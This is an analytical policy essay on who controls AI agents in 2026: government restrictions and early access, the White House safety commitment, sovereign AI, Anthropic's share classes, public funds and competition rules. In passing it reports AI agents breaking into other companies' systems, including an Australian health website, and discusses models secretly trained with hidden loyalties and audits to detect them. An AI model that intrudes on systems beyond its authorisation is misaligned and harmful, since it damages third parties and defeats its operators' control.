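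The government began to relent on June 26, when it let selected American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this a "fragile truce". DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The Commerce Department said it could reimpose the restrictions.

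This is the year's clearest example of state control. The government used a letter with a weak legal basis to remove a product with hundreds of millions of users, and its maker obeyed without waiting for a court. The terms of the truce show that the government also depended somewhat on Anthropic, since it wanted Mythos for the country's defenses and relied on the company to find and report problems.

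### Government access before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026). It told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, decides which models are powerful enough to count. The order says it doesn't authorize any mandatory license.

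OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company objected to making such government control over access the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch in early July.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner also argues in the Center for American Progress article that the steps together amount to such a system, though no single step created it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had reached the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

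Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit scheme without a basis in statute, which suggests OpenAI could legally have refused. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after Anthropic lost its best products, so the threat was probably enough without a law behind it. The arrangement is also hard to challenge in court, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to contest.

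Secrecy removes another check. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but has not published it. The Center for American Progress points out that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other, though it has no evidence that this has happened. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the process to "a secret regulatory regime".

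### The White House commitment

The government was much less demanding about how companies control their own agents. In September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, Trump invited technology executives to lunch. They left with a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding" and, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, "almost like a constitution". It calls for each company to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and set up a board committee to receive the reports.

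Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed "morally binding" safety commitments with the White House, but nobody announced a means of enforcing them (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). No public authority will receive the auditors' reports, according to Görgen (2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been planning their own standards body since July.

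The commitment is evidence that the companies are independent, because they kept the right to choose their auditors and judge the results. Signing the same promise also makes it harder for officials to play competing companies off against each other. Nvidia's chief executive told reporters that developers were "moving together as one". But the companies have this independence only as long as the government allows it. The Commerce Department kept all the powers it had used in June, and Trump said he might set up a ten-person board to police the industry.

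### Research on breaking codes

In the dispute over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure, the government and the AI companies come closer to depending on each other. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and another federal body that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. It isn't clear whether all three companies paused.

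In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had both found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had reported these to the government, consulted it closely on what to disclose, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. But they announced no pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the administration and the companies coordinated their public messages that day.

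Three days later the NSA denied that it was slowing technology down and said it was protecting the companies from foreign spies. The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that the agency was considering stricter rules, possibly including security clearances for researchers on sensitive projects and a right to see important findings first.

The government learned of the weaknesses from the companies, which in turn needed official help to persuade banks, hospitals and other organizations to replace their encryption. The public record is not enough to determine which side prevailed, because a company could have stopped some work without saying so. If the NSA's rules take effect, the government will gain power relative to the companies.

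### American and Chinese capacity

China is the only other country with developers close to the frontier, and it has far less compute. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best ones do less work for the same electricity.

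The estimate compares only two sites, so it doesn't measure the total gap in compute between the two countries. Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones, so the gap in compute hasn't produced an equally large gap in quality. A shortage of chips probably limits the number of agents Chinese companies can run in China more than it limits the quality of their models.

Releasing models openly partly solves this problem, because users abroad supply the chips. A bank in Brazil can run a Chinese model on Nvidia hardware it bought. The developer earns little and can't monitor or switch off the bank's copy, so China gains much less direct power over the bank than the United States would if the bank used Fable. But engineers who build on Chinese models may prefer them later, and the models may carry their developers' political restrictions.

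Open-weight models also limit American power. The June order worked because Fable ran on computers that Anthropic rented and could disconnect. Export controls can restrict a published model only at certain chokepoints, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Restricting a hosted model also gives foreign customers a reason to choose one that Washington can't restrict, and RANE warns that this could help Chinese developers win markets.

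### Could one country outgrow all the others?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson argues that a country that leads in AI might come to produce almost all the world's output without conquering anyone. Today rich economies grow at similar rates, so their shares of world output change slowly. Davidson expects growth to speed up once AI and robots can do nearly all work, including building more robots and improving AI. A larger automated economy would then grow faster than a smaller one, so an early lead would widen.

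If economies grew much faster, even a fixed delay between countries would matter much more than it does now. Suppose two equal countries follow the same growth path, one of them a year behind. If their economies grow by 3% a year, the leader's economy is 3% larger. If both double every three months, the leader's is 16 times as large and produces 94% of their combined output.

There are several strong objections:

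- **Copying.** Followers can buy, steal or rediscover the leader's technology, and good open-weight models would help them. If the delay shrinks from a year to three months, the leader in the example is only twice as large.
- **Materials.** Robots and power stations need land, metals and energy, many of which are in other countries. Those countries could charge high prices for them or refuse to sell.
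- **Limits to growth.** Growth that fast would have to slow down eventually, and a follower on the same path would then catch up. Davidson's answer is that the leader might have used its head start to claim resources in space, which is the most speculative part of the argument.
- **Resistance.** Rivals would see the gap opening and could threaten war or sabotage while they were still strong enough.

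Current growth figures do not resemble Davidson's scenario, which depends on robots as much as on agents. China has the world's largest manufacturing industry, so it might be better placed than its supply of chips implies. The argument is a good reason to watch how quickly machines can produce more machines, but weak grounds for predicting that any particular country will dominate.

### Spreading a technology widely

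In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studies three industrial revolutions and finds that the countries that pulled ahead were those that spread a general-purpose technology through many industries, which took decades. Many accounts of history instead attribute national power to inventing the most important new technology and dominating the industry that makes it.

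In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other advanced chemicals. The United States did more to spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories, and it became the leading economy. In the 1980s Japan dominated parts of the electronics industry, but American businesses adopted computers more widely and Japan never overtook the United States. Ding attributes the difference largely to education, since adapting a technology to local needs takes many ordinary engineers, not just a few brilliant inventors.

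A country that is weaker at inventing agents can still gain more from them if its firms use them more widely. In a hypothetical example, one country has the best agents, which raise a firm's output by 30%, but the firms using them produce only a tenth of its output, so its economy gains 3%. Another country's older agents raise a firm's output by 20%, but the firms using them produce 40% of its output, so its economy gains 8%.

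Ding's conclusions rest on three historical episodes, and AI could weaken the link between skills and adoption. If agents can install and adapt themselves, a country may need fewer engineers to spread them. This could speed up adoption everywhere, or mostly where companies can afford the most agents. Davidson's scenario goes further and assumes that an automated sector can keep growing without the rest of the economy learning to use it. The two arguments differ mainly on whether people's ability to adopt new technology will continue to limit growth.

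Ding's argument is encouraging for countries that have no frontier developer, because it implies that they can prosper by importing agents. But a factory that rents an American agent could lose access to it if the US government intervened, whereas a German factory that bought an American machine tool in 1900 could keep using it whatever the US government decided.

### What a dependent country loses

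A country whose work runs on foreign agents can lose access because of a dispute it has no part in. The June order resulted from an argument between American officials and an American company about a safeguard, yet it cut off users in every country. An importer in Rotterdam could switch to another model, but if a tax office, several hospitals and half of a country's banks had to switch in the same week, they would probably run short of people to test the replacements.

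Foreign governments may also be the last to learn about problems. Görgen describes how an OpenAI agent broke into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI knew by August but didn't tell the Australian government until September 10, when it wrote to a public mailbox. No foreign government took part in the White House commitment later that month, although the companies that signed it have agents working all over the world.

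Depending on foreign agents costs a country far less when their providers have to compete. Suppose a clerk earns $40,000 a year and pays $12,000 of it in tax. The clerk's employer switches to a foreign agent that costs $5,000 a year, which raises the employer's profit by $35,000. If the government taxes profits at 25%, it collects $8,750 of that and is $3,250 worse off, not counting any support for the clerk. If the provider later gains enough market power to charge $30,000, the extra profit falls to $10,000 and the tax on it to $2,500. The government is then $9,500 worse off than when the clerk was employed, and $30,000 a year leaves the country instead of $5,000.

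### What "sovereign AI" can restore

Many governments have responded with "sovereign AI" programs, which pay for data centers or models under national control. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns ownership and jurisdiction, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to run and change a system. The distinction is useful because a country can pass strict laws about AI and still lack the electricity, cooling and network connections to run it. Cruzes works for a company that makes network equipment, which may explain the paper's emphasis on physical infrastructure.

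The simplest program puts a foreign cloud company's data center on national soil. This keeps data nearby and gives local police and courts something to seize, but the company can still change the software remotely. An American company also remains subject to American law, including the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data it stores abroad.

A country regains much more control if a domestic operator runs open-weight models on its own chips. Nobody abroad can then withdraw the model or read the work, and a slightly older model is probably good enough for most public services. The country still depends on foreign chips, but a cutoff would take time to hurt because the existing chips would keep working. If the world's compute tripled every year, the country's share would fall to a ninth of its former level in two years.

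Most countries can't train a frontier model at home. Anthropic's compute bill of close to $40 billion a year would be 4% of the GDP of a trillion-dollar economy. Cruzes also points out that training needs large numbers of chips working closely together, so a country can't easily spread it over many small sites. A country that can run models but not train them has only "partial AI sovereignty".

Governments often buy the equipment for such programs from the countries they want to depend on less. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urge Washington to treat its program for selling American AI abroad as economic statecraft. A data center that a country buys to become more independent may therefore give the seller's government influence over that country.

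A few countries have leverage at other points in the supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. The Netherlands could in principle answer an American cutoff by withholding machines or repairs. But ASML's machines contain American parts, and the two countries are military allies, so the Dutch government would risk a great deal by doing so.

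## Ways to spread ownership or limit what owners can do

A citizen could get a check from an AI company every year and still have no say when the company raises its prices or withdraws a model. Proposals to spread the income from agents should therefore be judged separately from proposals to give users or public bodies residual control. Other proposals would leave control with the companies but limit what they may do with it. Goldstein and Salib would leave the market for models alone for now, though they too want to spread its gains.

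### Shares without votes

Anthropic's stock offering in November 2026 let the public buy a claim on the company's income. Anthropic (2026) reported that it and some earlier shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Seven business partners, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

Few of these investors gained any control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before the sale, describes five classes of share:

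| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total |
| N | Business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | None | 50.1% on most matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |
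| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Only on a few matters |

If Anthropic paid a dividend of $1 a share, someone with 50 Class A shares would receive $50, and the founders' Class F share would earn nothing. But if every Class A shareholder voted to replace a director, the founders could use the Class F share to outvote them by 50.1% to 49.9%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, points out that Anthropic warns these investors in its filing that their votes usually won't change the result.

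The founders' control has limits. If most of them can't agree, their votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. Their control ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the founders' company. The trust chooses most of the directors and has no expiry date, but Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Several groups therefore share control, but the public doesn't choose any of them.

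The best argument for this arrangement is that ordinary shareholders might press Anthropic to release a profitable model that its staff considered unsafe. But the arrangement would also protect the founders if they were taking the risk. Giving shareholders more votes wouldn't give the public much say, because the offering covered only about 6% or 7% of the company, and people without savings couldn't buy any.

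The partners that bought Class N shares can have influence without votes. Nvidia can't vote on Anthropic's directors, but Anthropic needs chips, so it has reason to listen to Nvidia. A retired teacher with the same kind of share wouldn't have that leverage.

### Citizens' funds and government stakes

A fund could pay people who own no shares. In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that would hold 5% of the company. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. The fund might give to nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, such as workers who lose their jobs.

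At the offering price, the fund's 846.8 million shares were worth about $70 billion. Selling them all would raise about $200 for each American, or less than $9 for each person in the world. Anthropic owns the fund outright and decides how to spend the money, so nobody outside the company has a right to a payment.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer in June. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would take half of every "systemically important" AI company, from model developers to chipmakers, and make annual payments to all Americans, according to *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026). Half of Anthropic was worth about $700 billion at the offering price. If the fund paid out 4% of that each year, every American would get about $80 a year. Half of Nvidia would add about $290 if the company is worth $5 trillion. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early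 January 2027.

Other proposals involve smaller stakes. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders that the public should have equity in AI companies but that 50% was too much. By July OpenAI was considering giving the government 5%, according to Semafor's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026). President Trump had said on June 10 that the administration was exploring stakes in major AI companies. The federal government already owns shares in 40 companies, according to Klaassen's *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026).

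A government's stake in an AI company can come with or without voting rights. Under Sanders's bill, the government would use voting shares and board seats to block decisions it considered harmful, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes the idea. Tech Policy Press describes a milder version, in which governments hold small non-voting stakes, or warrants (rights to buy shares later at a set price), in AI companies that benefit from public contracts, energy or computing. Alaska has long paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, with no vote in any oil company attached.

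Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) calls government equity stakes in AI companies "fundamentally unworkable". *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), an essay on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's website, points out that a government that gains when AI companies' share prices rise has a reason to weaken regulation, suppress competition and encourage careless uses of AI. It adds that Norway's national fund owns large stakes in oil companies but doesn't seem to have made them greener.

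One reply is that governments already profit from these companies through taxes. The US government takes 21 cents of each dollar of corporate profit. A 5% stake would raise its interest only slightly, to about 25 cents, while a 50% stake would raise it to about 60 cents. The conflict of interest therefore depends heavily on the size of the stake. It also depends on which companies the government owns shares in. A government with shares in OpenAI but not in its competitors would gain from protecting OpenAI, whereas the corporate tax covers them all.

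Supporters and opponents also want different things from a stake. The Nation (2026) defends public equity as a question of democracy, of whether the public will have a meaningful say in how a few companies change work and public debate. Non-voting shares would not give the public that say. But voting shares would make the government a part owner of companies that, in the words of the International Center for Law & Economics' *Don't Put the Government on the Cap Table*, influence what Americans "ask, read, write, and believe". Giving board seats at AI companies to the administration that ordered the removal of Anthropic's models in June could easily concentrate power further. A small non-voting stake in many companies would avoid most of this, but it would spread only income.

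### Public computers and models

Open-weight models already give residual control to anyone with suitable hardware, and the best ones are only months behind the frontier. Sharp and colleagues point out that customers of hosted models, by contrast, may be unable to adapt them to private data. But open release is a weak long-term solution because companies can stop doing it. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar expect platform companies such as Meta and Google to forbid the use of their open models in agents that draw revenue away from their platforms. Chinese models must follow Chinese government rules.

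Kapoor and colleagues want democracies to develop their own models alongside private ones. They also want governments to provide affordable computing, because a good agent may need more computing power than a phone or laptop has. Public bodies could run agents themselves. Sharp and colleagues suggest that a publicly run agent could fill in forms and claim benefits for people who now miss out because the paperwork is too difficult.

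Governments have made some progress on computing. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, reported that the US Department of Energy planned nine supercomputers at three national laboratories. The largest one for AI would have 100,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip has the computing power of two or three H100s, the machine would have 11% to 17% of the computing power OpenAI was probably using at the end of 2025. Technology companies are partners in the project, so the government would still depend on its suppliers. The computers are also mainly for research, and wouldn't run a small importer's purchasing agent.

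Research computers can help restrain private owners. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) argues that universities need enough computing power to check companies' claims about their models without depending on those companies. Free cloud credits are useful, but they can steer researchers toward topics that suit the provider.

Cost is the obvious objection to a public model, since matching Anthropic's spending on compute would take close to $40 billion a year, or about $120 per American. But a government could spend less on a model that isn't the best in the world, and much less if it adapted an existing open-weight model. If the public model were good enough to run hospitals and tax offices, a private company could do less harm if it withdrew its own model.

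*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes that the government take over frontier developers cheaply if investors decide they are worthless. The proposal seemed less far-fetched in August, when technology shares were falling, than it did after Anthropic's record stock offering. Nationalization would also give control to whoever runs the government. Several independent public operators, such as universities, cities and national agencies, would be safer than one, even if their models were somewhat weaker.

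### Agents that answer to their users

Kapoor and colleagues use the term "agent advocate" for an agent that represents its user as a lawyer should represent a client. A platform agent sits between buyer and seller and serves the company that owns it. The importer in Rotterdam might run an advocate on its own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. The advocate would keep the importer's top price secret and compare factories across several marketplaces, none of which could pay it to change the shortlist. It would also deal directly with a factory's agent when that was cheaper.

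Such agents would need credentials that show who answers for them and what they are allowed to do, and common communication rules so that agents from different companies can deal with each other. They would also need clearinghouses, independent services that handle transactions between agents, check for fraud or collusion, and take complaints. Kapoor and colleagues don't expect the clearinghouses to turn into new platforms, because each would do one limited job instead of bundling search, payments and messaging. That seems optimistic, since every seller might have to go through a popular clearinghouse.

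The proposal also depends on platforms giving these agents access. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could forbid platforms from blocking agents' access to the screens human users see, and perhaps require them to give authorized agents a direct connection. The United States has no such general rule, and Amazon continues to fight outside shopping agents there.

The hardest objection is that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent will serve its user's interests. A company that sells honest agents might later start taking commissions. Earlier attempts to free users from large platforms often failed, but Kapoor and colleagues argue that agents have a better chance because they can work across several platforms, which weakens the network effects that defeated earlier challengers. Users with an open-weight model and portable records could also replace a company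 that changed its behavior. Most people may still choose a platform's agent for convenience, so advocates are more likely to be an alternative than the default.

### The right to connect and to leave

The European Union's Digital Markets Act limits what large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, can do while leaving them in private hands. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is very large and one of the services the law covers has more than 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Covered services include virtual assistants, search engines and operating systems. Among other duties, gatekeepers must let users switch services and must not favor their own products in rankings. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

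So far the law affects AI assistants mostly through older products. Google is a gatekeeper because of Android, so the law requires it to give competitors the same access to Android's features as its own services. In January 2026 the European Commission began setting out what this means for AI, and in April it drafted measures to open those features to other assistants. A rival assistant might need them, for instance, to respond to a voice command or act inside other apps, as Google's Gemini can.

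This would weaken the advantage of a default assistant without making Google give away Gemini or Android. But access to a phone's features could also let a badly made assistant leak messages or spend money without permission. Regulators could reasonably let Google require security tests, as long as Gemini has to pass the same ones. Companies can also withhold products. In 2024 Apple delayed several AI features in the EU and blamed the DMA. Some European users may therefore wait longer for new features in exchange for more choice later.

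Another European law, the Data Act, makes it easier to leave a cloud service. It has applied since September 2025, and from January 2027 it will forbid charges for switching. Customers can demand their data in a usable form, though providers can withhold trade secrets. If the importer's agent platform counts as a cloud service, the law could help the importer move its old messages and supplier records. It is less clear whether the law would cover what the agent has learned from them, such as its notes on which factories tend to deliver late.

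### Equal treatment and separation

A rule based on the idea behind common carriage could require model developers to treat competitors that build on their models the same as their own products. If Anthropic sold Claude to a rival coding company, it would have to offer the same speed, usage limits and release dates that its own coding agent gets. Ramzanali and Wheeler want to stop developers from favoring some companies over others. A regulator could test speed and limits from outside, but would find it harder to check whether competitors get the same advance knowledge, because a developer's own staff know what the next model can do months before outsiders.

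AT&T evaded similar duties for decades, which is the strongest historical argument for separating a platform from the products that compete on it. Kapoor and colleagues suggest governments could bar large platforms from controlling the agents that come between users and particular services, perhaps in banking or health care. People would lose some of the convenience and lower prices that integration can bring, but they would lose less if separation applied only in fields where biased advice would do serious damage.

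American courts have been reluctant to go that far. In September 2025 a federal judge who had found that Google monopolized search refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. The judge instead barred exclusive contracts for Google's search engine or its Gemini assistant, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Such an order gives other assistants a better chance to reach customers, but Google keeps its products and its reasons to favor them.

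Marciniak argues that competition rules also need to give people a way to challenge decisions. The danger is greatest when people need a service, can't easily replace it, can't see how it makes decisions, and have nowhere to appeal. Having two competing providers might make the service easier to replace, but both could still reject the same small factory without explanation. A right to an explanation and an independent review would help that factory even if the market stayed concentrated.

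### Keeping control of models from one person

None of these rules would stop an executive from secretly training a company's models to serve a small group. 80,000 Hours warns that a model with such a hidden loyalty could pass it on to later models, including ones that governments and armed forces use. It considers audits of models' behavior and tight internal security promising ways to prevent this.

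A company could record every change to a model's training, keep the record where executives can't alter it, and require several people to approve each change. Suppose five people have the access needed to add a hidden instruction, and each has a 10% chance of being willing to do so. If any one of them can act alone, there is a 41% chance that at least one is willing. If three have to agree, the chance that enough of them are willing falls below 1%. These figures assume that the five decide independently. If a chief executive chose all five for their loyalty, the rule would offer much less protection.

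Outside auditors are useful because the chief executive can't promote or dismiss them. They need access to training records and internal models, since a test of the public product could miss a loyalty that exists only in an unreleased model. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic is willing to accept evaluators who work inside the company even if its competitors don't. Under the September agreement at the White House, however, companies choose their own auditors and no public authority receives the results.

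80,000 Hours acknowledges that even rigorous testing might miss a model's hidden loyalty, and that people in charge could remove safeguards once they became inconvenient. A law could make removal harder by requiring companies to tell a regulator when they remove a safeguard, and by protecting employees who report violations. But a government that can read the records may also learn how to misuse the models. The records would be safer if auditors answered to bodies such as a court and a legislative committee, and not only to the president.

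### Wider access and misuse

Giving more people control of capable agents also gives criminals more control of them. Kapoor and colleagues list fraud, cybercrime, harassment and weapons development among the possible misuses. They add that people often find ways around models' safeguards and will probably continue to.

Cheap agents could lead to many more cyberattacks even if the attacks don't become more sophisticated. Suppose an attempted break-in costs $100 and has a 1% chance of earning the attacker $5,000. Each attempt brings in $50 on average, which is less than it costs, so the attacker probably won't bother. If an agent cuts the cost to $10, each attempt makes an average profit of $40, and the attacker has reason to try thousands of targets.

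Open-weight models make misuse harder to stop, because no developer can recall them or see what their users are doing. But keeping models closed doesn't prevent misuse, because attackers could get around a hosted model's safeguards or buy illegally resold access, although the developer can close any accounts it catches. Governments can reduce the harm without restricting any model by helping hospitals and small businesses secure their systems.

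Open models will probably become more dangerous as they improve. They are roughly four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, so a dangerous ability in today's best closed models could be freely available by next summer. Kapoor and colleagues accept that user-controlled agents don't solve this problem and might embolden malicious users. The credentials they propose would help websites refuse anonymous agents, but wouldn't stop hackers who bypass those checks by breaking into a system.

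The safest measures spread income or divide control without releasing a model's files. Citizens' funds, for example, spread income without adding users. Rules that require several people to approve changes to training can reduce misuse, because they make it harder for an employee or spy to tamper with a model. Portable records let customers move between hosted models, and each developer can still close a criminal's account.

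A duty to treat all customers equally could force a developer to sell to attackers. The law could let developers refuse customers for published safety reasons, as long as an independent body quickly reviewed disputed refusals. A bank that a developer had cut off could then get its agents back if the reviewers found that the stated danger was an excuse. Developers could also license several independent companies to host the same closed model under common security rules. Customers would no longer depend on a single host, but each additional host would give thieves another place to steal the model's files.

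Slowing the development of dangerous models is another option, but it can protect the leading companies from competition. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they can slow down together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's response. Without an exemption, a company that wants to pause may fear losing customers if it pauses alone, or breaking the law if it agrees with competitors to pause. A narrow exemption could cover safety tests and temporary limits on training, but not prices, customers or sales to competitors.

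Delaying wide release of the strongest models may be the best available compromise. During the delay, organizations that protect hospitals, banks and power grids could use a model to find and repair weaknesses. Anthropic's early release of Mythos to selected partners worked somewhat like this, but the company chose the partners, and the government later took part in such choices without publishing its rules. An independent panel could publish the criteria for early access, hear appeals from organizations it left out, and set a date by which the developer must either offer the model more widely or explain why it is still too dangerous.
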